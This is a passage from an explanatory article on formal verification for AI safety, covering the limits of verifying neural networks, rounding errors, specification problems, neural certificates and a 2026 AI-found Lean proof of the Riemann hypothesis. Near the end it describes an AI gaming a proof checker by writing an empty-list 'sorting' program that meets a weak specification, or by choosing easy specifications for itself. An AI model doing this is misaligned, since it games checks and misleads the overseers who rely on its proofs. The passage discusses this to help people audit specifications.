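Suppose a tiny network takes an input x between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two, so its output is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit computes that both lie between 0 and 1, so it can only bound the sum by 2. To prove that the output stays below 1.5, it has to treat positive and negative inputs separately, which works because one unit is 0 in each case.

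Each additional unit may need such a split, which can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid most of these splits, and the size of the network they can handle depends on its structure and the property being verified. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far beyond what such tools can usefully verify.

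A proof must also account for rounding. In one common 16-bit number format, 2,048 + 1 equals 2,048, so a theorem about exact real numbers may not hold for the network as it runs. Even if a network is small enough to verify, someone must formally specify a property worth proving. This is easy for "every probability lies between 0 and 1", but "the model never manipulates its user" has no agreed formal definition.

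Ammann largely agrees that the weights of large models are intractable. The programme, Ammann says, aims to check the AI's output against a world model, which might contain some small networks, and does not seek guarantees about the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this should be easier, by analogy with chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

The 2026 plan also proposes neural certificates. An AI searches for a mathematical object, such as a Lyapunov function, whose existence implies that a system is safe, and a small trusted program checks it. Checking should take far less computation than searching, but the result still applies only to the system as modelled.

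### When machine-checked proof becomes cheap

In 2024, experts needed a great deal of work to prove even simple properties of software, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of that work. AI can now do far harder proofs. In November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Readers can trust the result without reading all those lines, as long as they trust the checker, the axioms, and the definitions and statement of the theorem.

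Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, so the hard part is proving it. In safety work, deciding exactly what to prove is often harder than proving it. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but saw much less evidence that it would help with modelling the world and collecting data. The new proofs support his expectation about proofs and do not contradict his view of modelling and data collection.

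Proving was a bottleneck in some areas. Engineers often know what an operating system or a cryptographic protocol should do, but the effort of verifying such software has grown steeply with its size, so ARIA's move into cybersecurity makes sense now that proofs take less effort. Alignment theory could benefit too, since a proof checker would have rejected Nayebi's mistaken limit on the discount factor, and an AI prover might find a stronger argument for many rounds. But a prover could not fix gaps in a robot's sensing, such as a lidar missing an obstacle between two beams.

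Dalrymple told ARIA that proof checkers are harder for AI systems to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case. This is true once the specification is fixed. But if the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, an AI can write a program that always returns an empty list and prove that it meets the specification. An AI that also writes the specification may choose one that is easy to satisfy. The 2026 plan notes that as proving becomes easier, trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions, and it funds tools to help people audit them.

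Proofs that take little effort can help with that audit. An engineer could ask the prover to show that the sorted list contains the same items as the original, and the failed proof would expose the omission. The same method would have caught the error in Kim and colleagues' simplified rule for an agent on a line, because nobody could prove from the rule that the agent stays above zero. The method works only for consequences that someone thinks to check, and it cannot reveal that a consistent model leaves out a pedestrian.
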